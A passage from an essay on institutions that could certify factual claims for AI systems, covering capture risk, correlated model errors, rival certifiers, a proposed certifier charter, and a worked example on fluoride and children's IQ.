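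Evans and colleagues doubt that the market alone would produce truthful AI systems. Customers can't pay to avoid falsehoods they can't detect, and some of the benefit of truthful systems goes to people who didn't buy them. They compare lying with corruption, which remains common in many countries even though most customers would presumably prefer honest companies.

Evans and colleagues worry most about capture. A faction could appoint sympathetic judges, who would issue biased rulings. Later judges might follow those rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems that had passed the biased tests, so the bias could outlast the people who introduced it. Evans and colleagues would therefore base rulings on evidence instead of precedent and treat many of them as provisional. They would also let an AI system express almost any view, as long as it added suitable caveats.

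Critics of the paper objected to the caveats because people often disagree about whether a subject is controversial, and so would disagree about which statements need a warning. A caveat can also mislead a user into thinking the experts are wrong, for example if a usually well-informed system says it has "no idea" whether a vaccine is safe when most experts think it is.

Others thought *Truthful AI* was too optimistic about resisting capture. One participant in an online discussion of the paper replied that capture is a matter of degree, and that most of the questions people ask, such as those about chemistry or a local doctor's qualifications, have little to do with politics. That is a good reason not to reject a certifier over a few biased rulings. One of the critics answered that an AI system trained on slightly biased rulings might learn to promote the bias instead of the truth, and apply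 it in cases the judges never considered. Nobody knows how likely this is.

### The arithmetic of shared error

Even an honest certifier will make mistakes, and every system that relies on it will repeat them. Suppose that five AI systems answer yes-or-no questions, that each is wrong 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A majority is wrong only if at least three systems are:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

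If five systems are each wrong on 5% of questions, and their errors are independent, at least three of them will be wrong on about 0.12% of questions, or one in 860. If all five copy one reference that is wrong 5% of the time, the majority will be wrong on one question in 20.

Copying also hides the error, because systems that share a reference all give the same wrong answer. If the systems are independent and one is wrong, at least one of the other four will almost always disagree, which gives the user a reason to check.

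Even partial copying makes the majority much less reliable. If the five systems rely on the shared reference for a tenth of questions and answer the rest independently, the majority is wrong about 0.6% of the time, five times as often as with full independence.

This argument against a certifier isn't decisive, because most people ask only one chatbot. Suppose certification cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%. Someone who uses a single system would see less than half as many errors, but for someone who compares five previously independent systems, the error rate would rise from 0.12% to 2%. A shared reference therefore helps the ordinary user but could harm the journalists and researchers who compare systems and might otherwise catch its mistakes.

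Today's systems are also far from independent, since they learn from much of the same web. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. Nobody currently achieves the ideal 0.12%, so a certifier would remove less independence than the simple calculation implies.

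### Would several rivals be safer?

With several certifiers, nobody could control every answer by capturing just one. Suppose each of five bodies has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that all five are captured is one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is captured is 41%, compared with 10% for a single body. Evans and colleagues recognise both effects. They tentatively favour several bodies while the institutions are new, and also suggest decentralised models such as Wikipedia.

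A more pessimistic participant thought biased groups had already captured almost every influential evaluator to some extent. That would make competing certifiers even more valuable. If each certifier had an independent 80% chance of capture, there would be a 20% chance that a single certifier was sound, but a 67% chance that at least one of five was. The public would still have to work out which certifiers were sound.

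Competition may also make certifiers worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as the credit rating agency Fitch gained market share, its older competitors, Moody's and Standard and Poor's, gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less useful for predicting defaults. Companies that need a rating can favour a generous agency, and AI developers could do the same with certifiers.

Each political side might also keep its own certifier. Grokipedia already offers an alternative to Wikipedia, and American medical societies publish vaccine advice that conflicts with the government's. A commenter in the online discussion of *Truthful AI* anticipated this. The commenter expected AI systems built to hold people's attention to say so many false things that only fools would trust them. But the commenter thought that people who followed the paper's advice might build prestigious "Ministries of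 Truth" that trained AI systems to follow a party line. People would be easier to deceive because they would trust any system the right ministry had certified.

One of the paper's authors replied that standards could be voluntary and people could choose among competing bodies. The commenter answered that individual choice would be enough to split the internet. Each major ideology would have its own systems, they said, and the many people who don't fully agree with any of them would have to put up with somebody's propaganda.

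The value of having several certifiers depends partly on what they publish. If two certifiers disagree and both publish their evidence, outsiders can find the study or judgement behind the disagreement. If they publish only lists of approved sources, their customers can do little more than choose between them. Rival certifiers are also less independent than their number suggests if they draw on the same research, as Roche and Cochrane did with Tamiflu.

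### The case for having no certifier

The remaining option is to certify nothing. Scientific knowledge advances partly because people challenge what most experts believe, and an official reference could make such challenges harder to find. A critic of *Truthful AI* pointed out that a sixteenth-century society using the paper's methods would have built a machine that recommended leeches for fevers.

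A much more recent example comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), which announced on social media on 28 March 2020, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne". Many infection-control specialists agreed, because they believed that the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fell to the ground. They classed particles larger than five micrometres as droplets, but particles much larger than that can stay in the air long enough for people to inhale them.

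In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise airborne transmission of COVID-19. The WHO soon accepted that it might happen in crowded indoor spaces, but did not plainly call the virus airborne on its website until December 2021. The delay mattered because ventilation reduces airborne spread, while washing hands and disinfecting surfaces do little to stop it.

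A certifier that deferred to the WHO would have approved the false statement. AI systems could then have repeated it millions of times a day, contradicting the scientists who were right. Such deference is plausible, since YouTube's chief executive said in April 2020 that the site would remove content that went against WHO recommendations.

A defender of certification could reply that the WHO's mistake was to be so certain. There was little direct evidence in March 2020, so a careful certifier would have given the claim a low confidence rating and an early expiry date. This would have helped only if the certifier's experts had noticed how weak the evidence was. Many of the people best qualified to sit on its panel had learned the five-micrometre rule and had no obvious reason to question it.

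Without certifiers, developers would still choose which sources to use, mostly without publishing their reasons, and a chatbot in 2020 might well have repeated the WHO's statement anyway. A public certificate would at least have given Morawska and Milton a specific claim to challenge and somebody obliged to answer them.

The opponents of certification are right, though, that every reference should be avoidable. Voluntary certification by a few independent bodies seems the least risky option, with governments funding some of the research but having no say in the judgements. Developers could also use certified claims mainly to test their models and check the models' answers, and keep training on a wide range of text. A model also trained on dissenters' writing could then give answers that contradict the reference, and the certifier could treat repeated contradictions as a reason to review the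 claim.

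## What rules would a credible certifier need?

Many of the failures that hurt the National Academies, the IPCC, Cochrane and others suggest a rule that might have prevented them. The ten rules below could form a certifier's charter, the founding document that binds its staff. In the last column, "experiment" means a controlled study supports the rule, "cases" means the experience of real institutions supports it, and "conjecture" means nobody has tested it.

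| Rule | Failure it answers | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remit:** certify factual claims only, and choose subjects by a published formula | The Leopoldina's advice to close shops; suspicion about why the Academies reviewed climate evidence when they did | People still have to settle the policy question themselves | Cases |
| **Panels:** draw members by lot from a qualified pool, and have everyone who edits a text sign it | Kennedy's hand-picked vaccine advisers; the hidden contributor to the judges' manual | Some of the best-informed people miss out | Experiment for auditors, conjecture for experts |
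| **Funding:** collect fees by formula into a pool, cap each payer at 10%, hold two years' reserve | Bond ratings that rose once issuers paid | Less income | Experiment for the pool, conjecture for the cap |
| **Threshold:** certify only with three-quarters of the panel and at least moderate certainty | Single governments blocking the IPCC | Many claims stay "uncertain" | Conjecture |
| **Dissent:** publish how many members disagree, and with which words | Experts softening a text until everyone can sign | Readers may give a lone dissenter too much weight | Conjecture |
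| **Appeal:** a new panel answers serious objections in writing within 90 days | Reviewers' ignored objections to the Himalayan glacier claim | Organised groups can flood the system | Cases |
| **Correction:** publish what was wrong, and keep "under review" separate from "false" | AI models repeating retracted papers | More publicity for mistakes | Experiment, in small models |
| **Expiry:** count from the last search for evidence | Cochrane's exercise review, dated 2024 but last searched in 2014 | Sound claims can lapse | Cases |
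| **Audit:** outsiders repeat a random fifth of the work | Gujarat's false pollution reports | A second team's wages | Experiment, for steps that have a right answer |
| **Log:** record every vote, edit and payment permanently | Unexplained removals of panel members | Less candour, more harassment | Cases |

### Separating facts from values

The remit rule is hard to follow because most public arguments mix facts with values. In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a way to separate them, later called the science court. Scientists on each side of a dispute would list the factual statements they relied on, and their opponents would accept or challenge each one. The challenged statements would go to a hearing, where the two sides could cross-examine each other before scientists from neighbouring fields, acting as judges. The judges would publish their view of the facts but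 would not recommend policies.

A US presidential advisory group worked out the details of a "science court" in 1976, but no government ever held a full trial. Minnesota's governor proposed one in 1977 for a dispute over the health risks of a power line, and the two sides never agreed on terms. Critics objected that cross-examination rewards skilled debaters and that a court is expected to name a winner even when nobody knows the answer.

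The first step, asking opponents which of each other's statements they accept, is still worth copying because it takes little effort and leaves a panel with less to decide. Using judges from neighbouring fields also makes sense, since they are less likely to share the mistaken assumptions of the field under dispute.

If the remaining disagreement is about what a study would show, the certifier could ask for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together and agree in advance what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the idea, tried it with Matthew Killingsworth. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, while Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. With Barbara Mellers as referee, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and reported in 2023 that happiness did level off, but only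 among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people.

Joint tests don't always settle a dispute. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions and tested them on 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, and neither side gave up its theory. A certifier would still have learned that it should certify neither. The main drawback of joint tests is that a new study can take years.

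### Why Congress closed one adviser and kept another

The US Congress has created two expert bodies that tried to be useful to both parties. The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, advised Congress on subjects such as nuclear weapons and medical technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. Its reports compared policy options without recommending any.

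This board was about as balanced as a political board can be, but its balance didn't save the office. Republicans won both houses in 1994 and wanted to show that Congress could cut its own spending. Critics called the reports slow, and some conservatives still resented the office's sceptical work in the 1980s on missile defence. Congress ended its funding in 1995, saving about $20 million a year.

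The Congressional Budget Office, which opened in 1975, has no such board. The leaders of the House and Senate appoint its director, whom either chamber can vote to remove. Both parties have attacked its estimates. In 2017, after it forecast that a Republican health bill would leave millions more people uninsured, some Republicans tried to abolish the division that estimates what bills cost. The House rejected the proposal by a wide margin.

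The most likely reason is that Congress needs the Budget Office to do its own work. The law requires a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and each party uses those estimates against the other. Members of Congress could easily ignore a report on technology. Two cases can't prove this explanation, but they suggest that a certifier should care more about being needed than about having a perfectly balanced board. It could start by supplying something developers need every week, such as answer keys for testing their models.

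The Budget Office also regularly publishes comparisons of its past forecasts with what happened. A certifier could similarly report how many of its claims at each certainty level it later had to change.

### How many votes?

The charter's three-quarters rule requires nine votes to certify on a 12-member panel. If certification required all 12, any one member could block it. If seven were enough, whoever controlled the appointments would need only seven allies.

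Drawing members by lot makes it hard for a dishonest faction to get the nine votes needed to certify a claim. If a faction makes up a fifth of a large pool of qualified experts, it has about a one in 16,000 chance of getting nine or more of the 12 seats. But it needs only four seats to block a claim, and it has about a one in five chance of getting them. The rule therefore protects much better against certifying a false claim than against leaving out a true one, a weakness it shares with the IPCC. Publishing the vote and the certainty rating for blocked claims would at least let readers see, for example, that eight of the 12 experts had accepted the evidence.

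Someone still has to decide who joins the pool, and that decision is the obvious target for anyone trying to corrupt the process. Published entry requirements, such as a minimum number of relevant papers, would make the pool harder to pack with allies, but they would also exclude capable outsiders.

### A log that nobody can quietly edit

The best precedent for the log comes from web security. Browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2011 someone broke into one of them, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed public logs that can't be altered without someone noticing. In 2015 these logs showed that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission, and browsers later stopped trusting its certificates.

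Google could spot those certificates because it knew which ones it had requested. Nobody has a similar list of true claims, so a certifier's log would expose broken procedures more reliably than wrong conclusions. Panels could deliberate in private so that members can speak candidly, and log only votes, drafts and reasons.

### Fluoride and children's intelligence

Fluoride in drinking water is a good test of the charter because it combines a fairly well-supported finding, an open question and a political choice. American towns have added fluoride to water since 1945 to prevent tooth decay. The US Public Health Service recommends 0.7 milligrams per litre (mg/L), the World Health Organization's guideline limit is 1.5 mg/L, and the US legal limit is 4 mg/L. Utah and Florida ended fluoridation in 2025, partly over fears that it lowers children's IQ.

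The first question is whether *high* fluoride exposure is linked to lower IQ. The National Toxicology Program (NTP), a US government body that assesses chemical hazards, began reviewing the research in 2016. Its first draft called fluoride a "presumed" hazard to children's cognitive development. The National Academies decided that the draft did not adequately support this conclusion, but stressed that it might be correct. Their *Review of the Revised NTP Monograph on the Systematic Review of Fluoride* (2021) examined a second draft. *NTP Response to the Review of the Revised NTP Monograph* quotes their finding that the second draft seemed to include "a wealth of evidence" but still fell short.

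The final version, the National Toxicology Program's *NTP monograph on the state of the science concerning fluoride exposure* (2024), makes a narrower claim. It finds with moderate confidence that higher exposure, such as drinking water with more than 1.5 mg/L of fluoride, is consistently associated with lower IQ in children. The program's *Fluoride Exposure* page adds that an association doesn't prove cause and effect, and that there were too few data to tell whether 0.7 mg/L affects children's IQ. The Academies' criticism worked much as the charter's appeal rule should, although the final report came almost five years after the first draft.

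Some of the same scientists then pooled the research in *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, 2025). They covered 74 studies, 45 of them from China and none from the United States, and rated 52 as having a high risk of bias. The gap between more and less exposed groups of children was about 8 IQ points in the weaker studies and 3 in the stronger ones (taking one standard deviation as 15 points). A panel could reasonably certify the association at moderate certainty and leave its size and cause open.

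### What happens at 0.7 mg/L?

The evidence at the recommended level is much thinner. Seven of the studies that Taylor and colleagues pooled compared groups whose water contained less than 1.5 mg/L. Together they showed no association, but the uncertainty range was wide, from about 5 IQ points lower to 7 points higher for each additional mg/L. The three stronger studies suggested harm, but their range was even wider and also included zero. Studies that measured fluoride in urine, which captures exposure from all sources, did find a small association below 1.5 mg/L, of roughly 1 point per mg/L.

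According to The Hospitalist (2025), the journal published the meta-analysis with two editorials that interpreted it very differently. The researchers had put their data online, so outsiders could check the work. Jané, Heathers and Grimes examined its methods, statistics and data in *Error Report #4*, and the researchers defended it in *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ*. A certifier's panel should read both before it votes.

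Two American studies have since appeared. *Childhood fluoride exposure and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2025) used a national study of high school students. It found no sign that recommended levels of fluoride lower cognitive skills, according to Scientific American's *Fluoride in Tap Water Not Linked to Lower Child IQ*. That study had to use school achievement in place of IQ, so the team did another. *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Fluoridation was not associated with IQ at 16 or with cognition up to the age of 80.

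A later study of pregnancy pointed the other way. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) describes how Katrina Simon and colleagues estimated the fluoride in 2,514 mothers' tap water and later tested their children. Above 0.675 mg/L, each additional 0.5 mg/L was associated with a score 3.36 points lower on fluid cognition, which includes problem-solving and memory. The study found no link with vocabulary or other learned knowledge. It was observational, so it can't show that fluoride caused the difference. AEGIS Dental Network's *Prenatal Fluoride Exposure May Be Linked to Lower Fluid Reasoning* reports that the investigators called for more studies on whether children are most susceptible before birth, soon after it or in early childhood.

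These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin students were born around 1939, before any American town fluoridated its water, so their mothers didn't drink water with added fluoride during pregnancy. The researchers counted some students as exposed from birth because a well in their county had enough natural fluoride, without knowing who drank from it. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about added fluoride in later childhood but weak evidence about exposure during pregnancy.

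Simon's result also implies very little harm at exactly 0.7 mg/L. If the association began at 0.675 mg/L and were entirely causal, water at 0.7 mg/L would lower the score by about 0.2 points, and water at 1.5 mg/L would lower it by about 5.5. However, the exact starting point is uncertain, and mothers also get fluoride from tea and toothpaste.

Other reviewers differ on how to read the research at low levels. The European Food Safety Authority's *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* (2025) counts two reliable studies that found an association at 0.7 to 1.4 mg/L and two that didn't. It warns that other differences between families could explain an effect of 1 to 4 points. *Water fluoridation today* (2026), a review favourable to fluoridation, reports that government committees universally find no adverse effects from 0.5 to 1.0 mg/L. A panel should label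 this claim "uncertain" rather than certify safety, because failing to find a small effect doesn't rule one out.

### The question to refuse

Whether a town should fluoridate its water depends on values as well as evidence. Two neighbours could accept every finding about fluoride and IQ and still disagree about how many prevented cavities would justify a small, unproven risk, or whether a town may treat people's water without their individual consent. The certifier should refuse to answer whether the town should fluoridate, and explain why.

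The certifier could still certify facts that bear on the decision whether to fluoridate water. For example, a 2024 Cochrane review estimated, with low certainty, that starting fluoridation may now spare the average child about a quarter of a decayed baby tooth. By the charter's threshold, that claim would also be "uncertain".

In 2024 a federal judge ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L posed an unreasonable risk and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act. The Ninth Circuit threw out the ruling in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) because the judge had insisted on waiting for the National Toxicology Program's report, although both sides wanted a decision on the evidence from the first trial. The judge must now rule on that evidence alone.

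Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* points out that the appeal judges did not decide whether fluoride at 0.7 mg/L is risky. In August, Food & Water Watch (2026) asked for more time to take the case to the Supreme Court. The ruling may be legally correct, since judges aren't supposed to run the parties' case for them, but it shows why a certifier shouldn't copy a court too closely. The certifier's panels must be able to look for evidence that neither side brought.

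The certifier's record might look like this. No certifier has issued it, and the votes, dissents and dates are illustrative.

| Field | High exposure | US recommended level | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is high fluoride exposure linked to lower IQ? | Does water at 0.7 mg/L lower IQ? | Should a town fluoridate? |
| Status | Certified | Uncertain | Refused as a value judgement |
| Wording | Children with higher fluoride exposure, such as from water above 1.5 mg/L, have lower IQ scores on average. | Studies disagree, and they can't rule out a small effect. | None; see the separate claims on tooth decay and cost |
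| Scope | Exposure from all sources; mostly studies from Asia; an association, not proof of cause | Exposure in pregnancy and childhood | None |
| Certainty | Moderate | Low | None |
| Main evidence | National Toxicology Program; Taylor and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues; two studies by Warren and colleagues; the 2026 pregnancy study | None |
| Vote | 10 to 2; two members would say "low" because so many studies were weak | 11 to 1; one member would certify a small effect in pregnancy | 12 to 0 to refuse |
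| Does not follow | "Fluoridated tap water lowers IQ" | "Fluoridation is proven safe"; "a court found it safe" | "The certifier opposes fluoridation" |
| Last search | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | None |
| Expiry | 1 December 2028 | 1 December 2027, or when the EPA publishes a draft assessment | None |

The EPA announced on 3 August that it had released the protocol for its own assessment (EPA, 2026). The later steps are a draft, peer review and public comment, according to a January fact sheet (EPA, 2026).

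### How an AI system should answer

If a user asks whether fluoride in tap water makes children less intelligent, a system using this record could reply: "The level US towns aim for, 0.7 mg/L, probably has little effect, if any, but researchers aren't sure. Studies at that level disagree, and a small effect is possible, particularly in pregnancy. Above 1.5 mg/L, moderate evidence links fluoride to lower IQ but doesn't prove that fluoride is the cause. Your water supplier can tell you your level. These findings date from December 2026."

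The first sentence goes slightly beyond the record, which doesn't include any judgment of what is probable. An auditor comparing answers with records should flag it, and the developer would have to start the answer with "Researchers aren't sure" instead. Users may find that less helpful, but it is what the panel agreed to.

The distinction between levels matters because, according to estimates cited by Taylor and colleagues, more than 2.9 million US residents get water with over 1.5 mg/L of natural fluoride. A parent whose private well has 3 mg/L should hear about the certified claim first, and also that the CDC already advises using other water for children aged eight or younger when fluoride exceeds 2 mg/L, to protect their teeth.

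If a user asks whether their town should stop fluoridating its water, the system should give the facts on both sides, explain that the choice also depends on values, and not present any opinion of its own as certified.

### Three attempts to break the charter

In the first case, a government wants the certifier to declare fluoridation harmful. It can't replace the panel, and if the certifier takes no more than a tenth of its money from any one payer, cancelling a grant would remove at most that tenth. The log would record the government's requests. But the government could demand documents for months, as the FTC did with NewsGuard, or tell AI developers that they will lose contracts if they use the certifier's claims. The charter can't prevent the second tactic, because its rules bind only the certifier. Publishing every claim free of charge would let other developers and foreign companies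 keep using them, though the certifier would lose some licence income. A government could also stop collecting the data that researchers need to produce studies for the panel to grade. Simon's study, for example, depended on routine measurements of public water supplies.

A dominant client would apply gentler pressure. Suppose five developers pay for the certifier, and the largest would prefer a simple "fluoride is safe" because users dislike hedged answers. The 10% cap on each funder's share of the budget limits how much income the certifier would lose if that developer left, and the formula prevents the developer from steering it towards easier subjects. But the cap also means that the five developers can cover only half the budget between them, and charities, universities and other subscribers may not provide the rest. The charter would protect the certifier's judgement if the largest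 developer left, but not its influence, because a developer with most of the users would take most of the certifier's audience with it.

An honest mistake by the panel is harder to detect. Suppose the panel had certified in April 2026, after the Wisconsin study, that 0.7 mg/L has no effect in pregnancy. An auditor who repeated the search would have found the same papers. The better safeguards are the threshold, which should have stopped the panel from certifying with so little evidence on pregnancy, and an appeal once Simon's study appeared.

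The certifier's record over many claims would help show whether its certainty ratings are accurate. If "moderate certainty" means being right about 80% of the time, 100 such claims should produce around 20 reversals, give or take four. Thirty would suggest that the panels were overconfident. This test works only if someone later does the research that exposes the mistakes. If all the experts share a mistake and nobody looks for it, as with the belief that droplets larger than five micrometres soon fall to the ground, the claims aren't reversed and the certifier's record looks excellent.
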